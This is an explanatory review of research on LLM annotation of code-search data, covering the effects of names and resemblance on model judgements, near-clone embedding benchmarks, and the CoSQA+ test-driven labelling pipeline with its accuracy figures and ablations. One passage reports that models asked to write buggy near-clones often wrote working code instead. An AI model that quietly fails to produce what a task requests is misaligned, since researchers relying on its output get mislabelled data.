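Names had a much bigger effect when the models had only a short description to judge the code against. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) asked models whether each of about 600 functions from CodeSearchNet matched its description. They replaced the names defined inside each function with either placeholders such as `func0` and `var1` or names from an unrelated function. GPT-4o-mini accepted the right description for 77% of the original functions, 59% of those with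 placeholders and 39% of those with misleading names. For Llama 3 70B the figures were 88%, 75% and 59%. Almost all the added errors were false rejections, although Llama also began to accept 18% of randomly chosen wrong descriptions when the names were misleading.

In a second test, the models chose between the function's own description and the description of the function that had supplied the misleading names. With placeholders, three of the four models chose correctly at least 98.6% of the time, so they could tell what the function was about without meaningful names. With misleading names, the same three models were wrong 21% to 27% of the time. The test only measures whether models recognise a function's topic, because the two descriptions were of unrelated functions.

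Names matter less when the code settles a narrow question. Shen and colleagues asked models for the types of 317 variables (whether each held a number, a list and so on), choosing variables whose types were determined by the surrounding lines. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points, and no difference from the original names was statistically significant. When names do mislead a model, it may still be confident in its answer. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, a 2026 comparison of how models and people understand obfuscated code, reports more high-confidence errors where renaming was most disruptive, even though accuracy was also higher there.

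Most of these judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models may be harder to mislead. *Solver to System* (Berman, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) pairs 32 Python programs that simulate physical processes, such as heat flow, with physically invalid twins that contain small defects, such as a flipped sign. One condition replaced the comments in each program with those from a program for a different kind of equation. With the wrong comments and reasoning turned off, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted only 25% of the valid programs, even after running code to check them. Gemini 3.7 Flash was robust to the altered comments and names. At its higher reasoning setting it was 93% accurate from reading alone, and at its lower setting it corrected its few errors after running the code. The sample is small, and Berman and colleagues note that the two Gemini versions differ in more than reasoning ability.

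### Changing behaviour but hardly changing the text

An experiment from the previous section is strong evidence against the idea that models judge only by resemblance. Jin and Chen used a correct and a buggy version of each HumanEval program. The two versions have nearly the same text, so a model that judged only by resemblance would accept both about equally often. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4o accepted most of the correct programs and hardly any of the buggy ones.

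Other researchers leave out the query and ask models whether two programs are equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every valid input. Programs that are not equivalent can differ by a single symbol. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) includes two programs that count the values greater than or equal to a target and a third that counts only those strictly greater, so the third gives a different output whenever the input contains the target. Equivalence experiments measure the influence of resemblance between programs, which is not quite the same as resemblance between a query and a program.

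In *EquiBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether 17 models could judge if two programs were equivalent, using 2,400 pairs. In the category closest to a fixed-text experiment, they deleted a piece of a C program. The two versions are equivalent only if that piece was dead code, which has no effect when the program runs, rather than live code. Both kinds of pair look alike. The models averaged 47.9% accuracy in this category, slightly worse than guessing, and the best, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached 68.8%. However, the programs were randomly generated and averaged 541 lines, so they were far harder to follow than a typical search result.

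The models also often failed to recognise equivalent programs that looked different. After a compiler had restructured programs for graphics processors, o3-mini recognised only 27.5% of the equivalent pairs. It correctly rejected 90.5% of the inequivalent pairs, but these combined code from different programs, so a superficial comparison would have caught most of them. Li, Wei and colleagues then took an equivalent pair that o3-mini had judged correctly and removed a line that makes parallel threads wait for each other. Without that line, a thread can read data before another has finished writing it. The model still called the programs equivalent, and did the same when the researchers removed another such line instead. It got both cases right when told that such lines were missing. This test covered only two edits to one pair, but the failure is what we would expect if the model judged by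 resemblance.

A larger study separates the influence of behaviour from that of resemblance. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, paired human-written solutions to the same contest problems. They counted two solutions as equivalent if both passed the problem's tests, and as inequivalent if one passed and the other failed. For the most accurate of their nine models, OpenAI's o4-mini, they fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the influence of each factor on the answer while holding the others fixed:

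$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.79 - 3.76\,N + 0.21\,S + \text{other terms}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model calls the programs equivalent, and $N$ is 1 for an inequivalent pair and 0 for an equivalent one. $S$ is CodeBLEU, a measure of how much two programs overlap in wording, structure and data flow. The other terms cover difficulty, length and programming language.

With those other terms at zero, the model labels 86% of equivalent pairs and 12% of inequivalent ones "equivalent". Raising $S$ by one unit (probably one standard deviation) increases the 12% to about 15%. Resemblance therefore has its own effect, but it is small compared with the effect of real equivalence.

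Problem difficulty had a clearer effect. From the easiest problems to the hardest, o4-mini's share of "equivalent" answers fell from 83% to 54% on equivalent pairs and rose from 6% to 33% on inequivalent ones. The model probably traces the code's behaviour but makes more errors when the code is complicated. If the solutions to hard problems merely looked less alike, both shares should have fallen.

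### Near-clones in an embedding search

The most carefully controlled experiment with near-clones tests search systems instead of annotators. These systems use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes from a text in such a way that similar texts get similar vectors. The system computes one vector $q$ for the query and one vector $c$ for each function, then ranks the functions by cosine similarity:

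$$\cos(q,c) = \frac{q \cdot c}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

*EXECRETRIEVAL* (Kapoor and Khan, 2026) introduces a benchmark of the same name with 939 Python tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed the queries and function names, and GPT-5.4 wrote nearly all of the code. Each task has a correct function, usually 7 to 10 tests, and four near-clones of the function, each with one deliberate edit, such as `<` changed to `<=` or two arguments swapped. The median edit changed a single character. Kapoor and Khan ran the tests on every function and kept a task only if the correct function passed all of them and every near-clone failed at least one. They later removed one malformed near-clone, which left 4,694 functions.

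Kapoor and Khan needed to run the code to label it correctly. In earlier attempts, Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote the near-clones, and 127 of 400 supposedly buggy functions were correct. Most of these came from requests for a function with the wrong meaning, for which the models often wrote a different algorithm that worked. In 40 cases the model wrote in its note on the bug that the code was correct. Only running the code revealed the other 87. If Kapoor and Khan had labelled the functions by what they had asked for, almost a third of the 0s would have been false rejections.

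They then banned that type of request, allowed only single edits and switched to GPT-5.4, after which 3 of 4,112 first-attempt variants passed their tests. They call the choice of model decisive, but they also changed the prompt, which could explain much of the improvement. Even a mechanical edit sometimes leaves behaviour unchanged. A 2026 study, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, also needed buggy copies of correct programs, and it likewise ran every edited program and discarded those that passed.

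But a function can fail a test and still be right for the query. One query in ExecRetrieval asks for the smallest power of two that is at least "a given positive integer". One of its near-clones lacks the opening check for inputs below 2. It still appears to give the right answer for every positive integer, but it fails because a test calls it with 0. Kapoor and Khan acknowledge that some tests may go beyond what the query covers.

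Of the 23 embedding configurations tested, the best used Google's Gemini Embedding 2, which ranked a passing function first for 33.1% of queries and in the top ten for all of them. For keyword search, the figures were 5.8% and 42.2%. When Gemini's first result was wrong, it was a near-clone of the right function in 624 of 628 cases.

Kapoor and Khan also calculated how often a passing function would come first if the collection contained fewer near-clones. The last row gives the result when the correct function and its near-clones are ordered randomly.

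| System | No near-clones | One | Two | Three | All (usually four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 99.3% | 67.8% | 50.7% | 40.2% | 33.1% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 98.4% | 71.8% | 54.1% | 41.8% | 32.9% |
| Mistral Embed | 92.8% | 61.5% | 42.5% | 30.4% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 97.6% | 61.3% | 40.9% | 29.0% | 21.4% |
| Random order | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 20% |

The best systems do only slightly better than random order. Eighteen of the 23 configurations do worse than random, and 13 put a passing function first less than 10% of the time. Rates this low can occur without a bias towards buggy code. Each edit moves the function's vector slightly, and may be about as likely to bring it closer to the query as to take it further away. The correct function then has to win something like four even-odds comparisons in a row, which would happen only 6% of the time. Averaged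 over all configurations, a near-clone scored at least as high as the correct function in 44.3% of comparisons.

Bigger bugs were only slightly easier to detect. Near-clones scored at least as high as the original in 39.5% of cases when the edit was longer than 20 characters, and in 43.4% when it was a single character. On a subset of tasks, Kapoor and Khan combined up to four bugs in one function and tested four of the embedding models. That rate fell from 49.0% with one bug to 47.6% with four bugs.

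Resemblance outweighed behaviour here, but the result doesn't transfer directly to a language model that labels code. An embedding model computes the function's vector without seeing the query and has to fit everything about the function into a few thousand numbers. The system then compares vectors in a single calculation, with no step for working out what the function returns for a particular input. An annotator model sees the query and the code together and can trace an example before it answers. GPT-4o's low acceptance of inserted bugs in HumanEval suggests that this makes a large difference. Kapoor and Khan limit their conclusions to the first stage of a search and leave tests of models that re-rank the results to future work.

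Embedding models can be trained to be sensitive to small edits. In *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026), an embedding model trained to decide whether a small edit changes what a program does was right 91% to 95% of the time on the three most common types of edit.

Embeddings can still affect labels indirectly, because datasets such as CoSQA+ use them to choose which functions the annotator sees. Nearly all of those functions resemble the query, so the annotator can learn little from resemblance about which ones work.

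### How much of the error does resemblance explain?

Models often reject correct code, which is the main evidence against the strong claim that they judge only by resemblance. The correct programs in Jin and Chen's experiment were the benchmarks' own solutions to the tasks, yet every model rejected many of them. GPT-4o rejected far more when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a repair. The code and the task description stayed the same, so resemblance can't explain the increase.

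This objection doesn't refute the weak version, which predicts that models will sometimes reject working code because it looks unfamiliar. That happened when Shen and colleagues removed the names. Judging by resemblance can therefore lead a model both to accept wrong code that looks right and to reject correct code that looks wrong.

The only estimate of how often this happens comes from the equivalence experiment by Sun and colleagues. They ran o4-mini three times on each of 900 pairs and found 81 that it got wrong at least twice. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning fixed 9 of these. For another 17, the model's answer was defensible and the recorded label was at fault, usually because the problem allowed several valid outputs. The researchers sorted the remaining 55 errors by hand:

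| What went wrong | Errors |
|---|---|
| The model understood the overall approach but missed a detail, such as a variable that one program never updates | 21 |
| It lacked knowledge, for example of how a library function handles duplicates | 17 |
| It noticed that the programs used similar methods and stopped there | 11 |
| It considered the right behaviour but misunderstood it | 6 |

The clearest resemblance errors are the 11 in which the model stopped early, which make up 20% of the total. Some of the 21 missed details could also belong in this group, since a model that has already judged two programs to match may check them less carefully. Counting all 21 would raise the share to 58%, which is probably too high because some of the missed details must have led the model to reject equivalent programs. With either count, many of the errors came from missing knowledge or faulty reasoning.

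Of the 72 cases that the step-by-step prompt didn't fix, two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, matched the recorded label on 36 and 31 respectively. All three models failed on 24. These counts don't measure general accuracy, because Sun and colleagues selected cases that o4-mini had failed and some of the labels were wrong.

Gong and colleagues' explanation is therefore plausible for code search labels, as one cause among several. Resemblance may well matter more in code search than in contest problems, because a query of a few words gives the model little else to check and repository functions often have descriptive names and documentation. However, none of these experiments used real search queries. A direct test would take query-code pairs from CoSQA+ that people have already labelled correctly by running tests, remove the documentation, replace the names, and have the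 same model label the pairs again.

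## How does a test-driven annotation pipeline work?

In test-driven annotation, a language model writes a test program for a query-answer pair, a computer runs it, and the result informs the label. The name comes from test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a test that fails and then writes the code that makes it pass. An annotation pipeline instead tests existing code and leaves it unchanged. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two uses of tests in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* because a test that helps to classify code plays no part in developing it.

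Gong and colleagues' pipeline for CoSQA+ first chooses 20 candidate functions for each query and then labels each one.

### Choosing the candidates

The queries come from CoSQA and average fewer than seven words. Huang and colleagues had already asked CoSQA's annotators to remove queries that were not looking for code, so Gong and colleagues could keep the queries and replace the answers with Python functions from CodeSearchNet.

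The pipeline keeps only functions that have an input and a return value. These are the easiest to test because a test can pass in a value and check what comes back. The rule excludes functions that only print something or write a file. Gong and colleagues also surveyed 200 people, most of whom had at most five years of programming experience, and 85.5% preferred search results with both an input and an output. Some of the labelled candidates are methods, which are functions that belong to a class, and the filter let through at least one whose only input is the object it belongs to.

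Three embedding models then compare each remaining function with the query. The score is the average of their cosine similarities:

$$s(q,c) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{m=1}^{3}\cos\big(E_m(q),\,E_m(c)\big)$$

where $E_m(q)$ and $E_m(c)$ are the vectors that model $m$ computes for the query and the function. Averaging makes the choice less dependent on the quirks of one model. However, a model whose similarities vary widely from function to function has more influence on the ranking than one whose similarities are all close to 0.8.

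The 20 highest-scoring functions go on to labelling. CoSQA originally took only the closest function, which is riskier because embedding models often rank a near-clone above the working function, as Kapoor and Khan found. CoSQA+ can still have missing positives, because a working function outside the top 20 gets no label.

### Labelling a pair

Gong and colleagues describe the labelling stage as a team of agents. Four of them are language models with fixed instructions, and the fifth is ordinary software that runs programs:

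- The screener reads the query and the function and answers 1 (a clear match), 0 (a clear mismatch) or 0.5 (unclear, or in need of testing).
- For unclear pairs, the generator writes a complete test program. It contains the function, anything the function needs in order to run, and several `assert` statements, each of which stops the program with an error if a stated condition is false.
- The executor runs the program in an isolated container, a closed-off environment in which unfamiliar code can't damage the host computer.
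- If the program stops because a Python module is missing, the fixer writes the command to install it, and the executor runs the program again.
- The arbiter reads the query, the function, the test program and the output, and answers 1 or 0.

In pseudocode, the whole procedure is:

```text
pool = functions that have an input and a return value

for each query:
    score every function in pool by its average similarity to the query
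    candidates = the 20 functions with the highest scores

    for each function in candidates:
        verdict = screener(query, function)

        if verdict is 0 or 1:
            label = verdict
        else:
            test = generator(query, function)
            output = run test in a container
            if output reports a missing module:
                install what the fixer suggests
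                output = run test again
            label = arbiter(query, function, test, output)
```

The fixer needs information about Python packages because a module and its package can have different names. For example, the module `cv2` comes in the package `opencv-python`. The fixer only handles missing modules, so it can't correct a badly written test. *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark of code completions that refer to things that don't exist, uses a broader repair loop in which Claude Sonnet has up to three attempts to install packages and system libraries or change build settings.

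Delulu discards any sample that does not run as expected. CoSQA+ has exactly 20 labels for each of its 20,604 queries, so Gong and colleagues evidently dropped no pairs and labeled even those whose test programs never ran properly.

The screener and the arbiter are both instructed to give the number before the explanation, as in Jin and Chen's longer prompts. The explanation is therefore more useful to a person who checks the label later than to the model that assigns it.

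### An example: creating a folder

Gong and colleagues illustrate the process with the query "python os check if folder exists and create otherwise". One of the candidates, slightly shortened here, is:

```python
def make_folder(file_path):
    parts = file_path.split('/')
    path = ''
    for part in parts[:-1]:
        path += part + '/'
        if not os.path.isdir(path):
            os.makedirs(path)
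    return file_path
```

The function splits a path at each slash and creates a folder for every part except the last. Its name and its calls to `os.path.isdir` and `os.makedirs` fit the query well, so a reader could easily miss the `[:-1]` that leaves out the last part. The screener's output was 0.5.

The generator wrote three test cases. The first calls the function with `test_folder/sub_folder` and checks that this folder exists afterwards. The second uses a folder that the test program has already created, and the third uses an empty path.

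The function created `test_folder` but not `sub_folder`, so the first assertion failed and the program stopped before running the other two cases. Those cases would have revealed little, because a function that only returned its input would pass both.

The arbiter labelled the pair 0. It correctly explained that the function creates only the parent folders and would do nothing if given a single folder name. No test had shown the second behaviour, so the arbiter must have found it by reading the code.

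The label is reasonable, but it depends on the path in the test. The parameter is called `file_path`, and the function was probably meant to prepare the folders for a file. It creates both folders if the path is `test_folder/sub_folder/notes.txt`, or if the original path ends with a slash. The function would have passed if the generator had chosen either path. Someone searching with this query, though, would probably pass in a folder's path without a final slash, and the function would then fail to create that folder.

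### Most labels do not involve a test

The screener sends about 33% of pairs, or roughly 136,000, to the testing stage. A model labels the other 276,000 or so by reading alone. Gong and colleagues report that 83.67% of the generated test programs were executable. If this rate holds for the whole dataset, a working test program informed about 28% of the labels.

Testing therefore can't correct a screener that is confident and wrong. Let $t$ be the share of pairs that go to testing, $e_s$ the screener's error rate on the pairs it labels itself, and $e_t$ the error rate on the tested pairs. The error rate of the whole dataset is

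$$e = (1-t)\,e_s + t\,e_t$$

With $t = 0.33$ and a screener that is wrong 5% of the time, 3.4% of all labels would be wrong even if every tested pair were labeled correctly. In a dataset of this size, that is almost 14,000 labels.

The arrangement makes sense if the screener can identify the hard pairs. It can quickly reject a date-parsing function when the query is about sorting lists, and a test would add nothing. The instructions let the model decide what counts as "clearly" matching or not matching and set no numerical threshold. The riskiest pairs are those where the model is confident for a bad reason. If a misleading name led the screener to reject a working function, as in the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the function would never be tested.

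### The generator sees the code it is testing

The generator receives the candidate function along with the query. It needs at least part of the function because a test has to call the function by name and supply the right kind of input, and a search query specifies neither. For example, one folder function might take a path, and another might take a parent folder and a name.

The drawback is that the generator can copy its expectations from the code. In the folder example, the test program checks that the function returns the path it was given. The query doesn't specify a return value, so the generator must have taken this requirement from the function. Functions tend to pass checks like this, because they only test that the code does what it appears to do.

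Gong and colleagues instruct the generator to test only the behaviour in the query, but the sample answer in the generator's instructions doesn't fully follow this rule. The sample query is "python remove all empty items in list", and the function takes a list and a second list of items to remove. One check in the sample test program is that removing an item that isn't in the list changes nothing, which is sensible for this function but isn't part of the query.

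The sample also shows the danger of testing a function outside its repository. The function calls a helper, `return_list`, whose code is not included, so the test program has to invent one. The invented helper removes every empty item from a list before returning it. In the first test case, the input is

```python
[1, 2, "", 4, None, "test", ""]
```

and the function should remove the empty strings. The test expects `[1, 2, 4, None, "test"]`. But the invented helper also removes `None`, so the function returns `[1, 2, 4, "test"]` and the test fails.

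Assuming that `return_list` just returns its input as a list, the function would fail this test with an accurate helper too, because it removes only the first of the two empty strings. A label of 0 would therefore be right, but the recorded failure would come from code that the generator made up. That code could also make a wrong function pass. If the test had expected all empty items to disappear, as the query asks, the function would have passed because the helper removed them. The sample is meant to show the generator what format to use, so it doesn't establish how often real test programs have this problem.

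Liang and colleagues recommend recording separately who chose a test's inputs, who decided the expected outputs, and what confirmed that those outputs were right. In CoSQA+, the generator produces both the inputs and the expected outputs in one step. There is no reference solution to confirm the expected outputs, so the only check on them is the arbiter's reading of the test.

### The arbiter can overrule the test

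A passing test does not automatically produce a label of 1. Gong and colleagues give the example of "python get timestamp seconds since epoch". The candidate function converts a date and time in a standard text format into seconds since the epoch, which is the start of 1970, from which many computers count time. The generator wrote three test cases, each pairing a date with the correct number of seconds, and the function passed them all.

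The arbiter still labelled the pair 0, on the grounds that the query asks for the current time and the function only converts a time that the user supplies. The query doesn't include the word "current", but that is the most natural way to read it. The generator had tested whether the function converts times correctly, which is not what the query asks for.

The generator made a similar mistake in another of Gong and colleagues' examples, which they list as a failure. The query is for a way to capture a notebook cell's standard output (the text its code prints) in a variable. The candidate is a method that retrieves output from an object that already holds it or can read it. The test program confirmed that the method could retrieve output, but it didn't check whether the method would capture what the cell printed.

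The arbiter's instructions make it easier to overrule a passing test than a failing one. It should answer 1 if the code meets all the requirements and both correct logic and passing tests support this. It should answer 0 if the code clearly fails to meet the requirements and either incorrect logic or failing tests support this. Neither rule covers a function that looks correct but fails its test, which can happen when the test is wrong or a package won't install. The arbiter has no "unclear" option, so it must choose 1 or 0, and if it gives the failed test too much weight, it falsely rejects the function.

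The arbiter must therefore determine why a program stopped. An assertion that fails because the function returned the wrong value is evidence against the function, but an error during test setup usually isn't. The output often distinguishes the two, but a wrong expected value produces the same kind of error as a wrong function. If a program stops at its first failed assertion, the arbiter also has no results for the remaining cases.

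Even for tested pairs, the final label therefore depends on both a test and a semantic judgement. The test shows what the code does on particular inputs, and the judgement determines whether that behaviour answers the query. Gong and colleagues report an accuracy of 93.9% for the whole pipeline.

### Scale and cost

CoSQA+ contains 412,080 labelled pairs, twenty times as many as CoSQA. The test programs average 4.31 test cases each, which implies more than half a million in total. Gong and colleagues also released a separate set of 1,000 human-verified pairs.

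Of the 20,604 queries, 17,118 have at least one function labeled 1, and 14,211 have more than one. Adding up the reported matches per query gives about 88,000 labels of 1, or 21% of all pairs.

The pipeline found no match among the 20 candidates for the remaining 3,486 queries, about 17%. Some may have working answers that the screener or arbiter wrongly rejected or that the embedding models ranked too low, and others may have no answer in the collection. Xue and colleagues blame many of CoSQA's bad pairs on the difference between its two sources, because search engine users often want something that no function in a public repository does on its own. CoSQA+ has the same problem because it draws on the same sources, but its pipeline can label all 20 candidates 0 instead of presenting a poor match as the official answer.

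The whole labelling process cost about $257, or roughly six cents per hundred pairs. An expert took about 8 minutes to label a pair by reading it and 34 minutes when the work included writing tests. At those rates, one expert working 2,000 hours a year would need about 55,000 hours (27 years) to label every pair in the dataset by reading, or 234,000 hours (117 years) if the work included writing tests.

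The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, because the pipeline doesn't test every pair either. If experts read all the pairs and wrote tests for only the 33% that the screener marked as unclear, they would need at most about 132,000 hours, or 66 working years. Having three experts label each pair, as Huang and colleagues did for CoSQA, would triple that time.

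## How much accuracy does execution add, and which step adds it?

In the evaluation of CoSQA+, the pipeline that runs tests was about five to eight percentage points more accurate than annotators who only read the code. Gong and colleagues measured this on 1,000 random query-code pairs. Three Python experts wrote and ran test programs for the pairs, and the researchers treated their majority verdict as the correct label.

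Against this standard they scored the pipeline, experts who only read the pairs, and three language models that also only read them. The intervals in the table come from the usual formula for a proportion $p$ in a sample of $n$ pairs:

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Annotator | Accuracy | Wrong labels per 1,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline with tests | 93.9% | 61 | 92.4% to 95.4% |
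| Experts, reading only | 89.1% | 109 | 87.2% to 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reading only | 88.3% | 117 | 86.3% to 90.3% |
| o1-mini, reading only | 88.1% | 119 | 86.1% to 90.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reading only | 86.3% | 137 | 84.2% to 88.4% |

The intervals that Gong and colleagues report are wider than these, and look too wide for a sample of 1,000.

The experts and the two best models are too close to rank. The pipeline's lead is more secure. All the annotators labelled the same pairs, so the comparison depends on the pairs where one was right and the other wrong. Let $b$ be the number of pairs that only the reader got wrong and $c$ the number that only the pipeline got wrong. The lead and its 95% interval are then

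$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The accuracies alone don't determine $b$ and $c$, but the interval is widest if the two annotators never made the same mistake. For the experts, that would mean $b = 109$ and $c = 61$, which gives a lead of 4.8 points, plus or minus 2.5. Even in this case, chance is an unlikely explanation for the lead.

These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because most labels in CoSQA+ are 0. Only about 21% are 1, so an annotator that labeled everything 0 would be right about 79% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 is about nine percentage points more accurate than that, and the pipeline is about fifteen points more accurate.

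The experts also agreed with each other more when they wrote and ran tests (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82) than when they only read the code (0.60). If about 21% of their labels were 1, two experts picked at random would have disagreed on roughly 6% of pairs with tests and 13% without. Some of this improvement may come from having more time to notice mistakes rather than from execution, since the experts spent about four times as long on each pair when they wrote tests.

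### Which step makes the difference

Gong and colleagues looked for the source of the gain with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system and measures the effect. They published one ablation in April 2025 and a revised one in a later version of the paper.

| Configuration | April 2025 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, reading only | 86.5% | 88.3% |
| Screener and arbiter, no test | 84.0% | 87.3% |
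| The same, with a test program that nobody runs | 83.3% | 85.2% |
| The same, with the program run but not repaired | 83.5% | 85.4% |
| The same, with a model guessing the program's output | 84.0% | 85.3% |
| Full pipeline, with the program run and repaired | 92.0% | 93.9% |

The single model in the later version is presumably DeepSeek-V3, since the scores are identical. Giving the unclear pairs to a second reader, the arbiter, did not help. The one-point difference in the later version is only ten pairs and could be noise, but there is no sign of a gain, so the full pipeline's accuracy does not come from the second reading.

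Writing tests did not help by itself either. The three configurations with an unexecuted, unrepaired or simulated test differ by no more than two pairs in the later version, and all three are slightly worse than having no test. Only the configuration in the last row is better than a single model, by 5.6 points.

In the April version, Gong and colleagues conclude that the fixer, which installs missing Python modules, is the most important component, but this depends on the order in which they added the components. They added the fixer last, so its measured gain included everything that execution made possible. If they had started with a container that already held the common packages, the fixer would have had few modules to install, and the gain would have appeared at the step that runs the program. The gain needs both steps, because installing modules helps only if the test is then run, and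 the run is of no use if it fails in the test's first lines.

The simulated configuration is better evidence that execution matters. In this configuration, a model reads the test program and predicts what it would print. The arbiter still receives a test and a result, and the main difference from the full pipeline is that the result is a guess. Accuracy was 8.6 points lower than with the full pipeline.

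This makes sense if the model predicts the output from the same reading of the code that produced its first answer. A model that overlooks the `[:-1]` in the folder function will also predict that the test passes, but running the code creates one folder too few.

### Why a broken test can be worse than none

Suppose a candidate function resizes an image with the `cv2` module, which the container doesn't have. The test program stops at the import, before it calls the function. The arbiter then receives a function that looks right and a test result that shows an error.

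The arbiter's instructions have no rule for a test that crashes before it reaches the function. If the arbiter treats the crash as a failure, it will reject working code, whereas without a test it would have judged the function by reading the code.

The gain from repair suggests that test programs often lacked a module. The pipeline made 146 errors on the 1,000 pairs without the fixer and 61 with it. The fixer can only change the outcome for programs that lack a module, so if the two runs were otherwise the same, at least 85 of the roughly 330 test programs lacked one. About 276 of the 330 ran in the end, so at most 191 (58% of the 330) would have run without repair.

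It also suggests that crashes misled the arbiter. If the fixer repaired 130 programs, or about 40% of them, a net gain of 85 would mean the arbiter had been wrong on at least 65% of those pairs before the repair, which is worse than chance.

Accuracy also fell by about two points when the arbiter saw a test program that had not been run. Misleading error messages can't explain this drop, because a program that isn't run produces none. Gong and colleagues suggest that such a program adds noise or irrelevant information. The generator may copy its expectations from the function, and the arbiter may then accept incorrect code because the assertions imply that it works. The assertions could also add requirements that the query doesn't contain, which could lead the arbiter to reject correct code. Accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of error became more common.

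The drop is a net 21 pairs. It would be statistically significant if the unexecuted tests switched fewer than about 115 labels between right and wrong, which is plausible because the tests could affect only the 330 or so unclear pairs. The drop in the April ablation was smaller, at 0.7 points. In the experiment by Moon and colleagues, unexecuted tests also lowered accuracy on unaltered programs.

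### The gain applies to a third of the pairs

The full pipeline is 6.6 points more accurate than the screener and arbiter without tests. Both configurations use the screener's own labels for the clear pairs, so the whole improvement has to come from the 33% that the screener marks as unclear. Within that group it is

$$\frac{6.6}{0.33} = 20 \text{ points}$$

About a sixth of the test programs never ran properly. If those tests did not improve accuracy, then accuracy rose by about 24 points on the pairs with a working test.

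The same figures show that the screener's error rate was at most about 9%, because it labelled about 670 pairs alone and the full pipeline made only 61 errors in total. If the rate was 5%, as in the previous section's example, accuracy on the unclear pairs rose from about 72% to about 92%. Many of the remaining errors would then be the screener's, and better tests couldn't fix them.

Testing every pair would have shown how large the screener's share is. It would have cost less than $800, even if the whole $257 labelling cost went on testing a third of the pairs. It wouldn't necessarily have improved the labels, since a bad test on an easy pair can turn a correct label into a wrong one.

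The 93.9% is therefore an average over all the labels, of which about 28% are based on a test that ran and the rest on reading the code, so it does not measure the accuracy of execution alone.

### How many labels are still wrong?

An error rate of 6.1% across 412,080 pairs implies about 25,000 wrong labels, an average of 1.2 per query. Given sampling error, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 31,000.

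The effect on the dataset depends on whether the errors are false acceptances or false rejections. At 93.9% accuracy, the pipeline mislabels 61 of 1,000 typical pairs, and it labels about 210 as matches. If all 61 errors were false acceptances, 29% of those matches would be wrong. If all 61 were false rejections, every match would be right, but the pipeline would have missed 23% of the working functions among the candidates. For someone who wants to use the matches as correct answers, false acceptances would be a serious problem and false rejections a much smaller one.

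### Other programming languages

Gong and colleagues also tried the approach outside Python and report accuracy gains of 12.17 points for PHP, 10.37 for Java and 8.44 for Go. All three gains are larger than the Python pipeline's lead over any annotator that only read the code.

The size of the gain depends partly on how many mistakes there were to correct, so a larger gain doesn't mean better labels. An annotator that improves from 75% to 87% gains 12 points but is still less accurate than the Python pipeline. The results do show that the benefit isn't limited to Python. It could have been, because Java and Go compile the whole test program before running any of it, so a single type error can block every test case, whereas Python often runs several cases before it reaches the faulty line. The fixer would also need to be replaced, since its instructions only cover Python's package installer.

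### How far to trust the ground truth

The main weakness of the evaluation is that the experts' ground truth and the pipeline's labels both come from tests, so some of the pipeline's advantage could reflect this shared method. For instance, the experts and the generator might both try only ordinary inputs and accept a function that fails on an empty list. If an annotator noticed the failure by reading the code, its correct label would be marked wrong.

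It is possible to work out how much of this would matter. Suppose that in $x$ of the 1,000 pairs the ground truth is wrong, the pipeline made the same mistake, and the reading experts were right. Correcting those labels would take $x$ correct answers from the pipeline and give $x$ to the experts:

$$939 - x = 891 + x \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 24$$

Twenty-four such pairs would erase the lead over the experts, and 28 would erase the lead over DeepSeek-V3. Those are small shares of the sample, but they are net figures, so any mistakes in the ground truth that favoured the readers would offset some of these pairs.

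Three experts with an alpha of 0.82 and about 21% matches would have split two to one on roughly 90 of the 1,000 pairs, which leaves those labels open to doubt. The majority was probably right on most of them, and its errors would have to run in a particular direction to produce 24 pairs of the damaging kind. Wrong labels seem unlikely to account for the whole lead, though they could easily account for a point or two.

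The ground truth could also understate the pipeline's accuracy. Gong and colleagues concluded that the human annotators were wrong and the pipeline was right in at least two of the disagreements they analysed.

Using tests to set the standard is still defensible, because running a function is the most direct way to find out whether it does what the query asks. A ground truth based on reading would have had the opposite bias, and with an alpha of 0.60 it would have been noisier. It would help if a second group of experts reviewed only the disputed pairs, with access to the test results but without knowing which annotator gave which label.

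The evaluation's second-stage checker adds little independent support because it is the same model as the annotator. If the model takes "timestamp seconds since epoch" to mean a conversion when it annotates, it will probably do the same when it checks, so its agreement is weak evidence that the reading is right.

### A headline figure that moved

The accuracy of the pipeline has had three published values. A version of the paper from February 2025 gives 96.4%, on 300 pairs. The version of April 11, 2025 gives 92.0%, as does *CoSQAPlus*, the dataset's record in the IEEE DataPort archive, which Gong last updated a day earlier. The figure of 93.9%, on 1,000 pairs, belongs to a later version that dates from the end of July 2025 at the earliest. (The first figure is slightly odd, because no whole number of correct labels out of 300 makes 96.4%. It would be 96.3% for 289 and 96.7% for 290.)

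The change in the pipeline's score matters less than the change in its lead. In February the pipeline beat the best single model by 13.4 points, and in the later version by 5.6. Most of the difference comes from the models that only read:

| Annotator | February 2025 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline with tests | 96.4% | 93.9% |
| Experts, reading only | 89.0% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.0% | 88.3% |
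| o1-mini | 81.6% | 88.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.0% | 86.3% |

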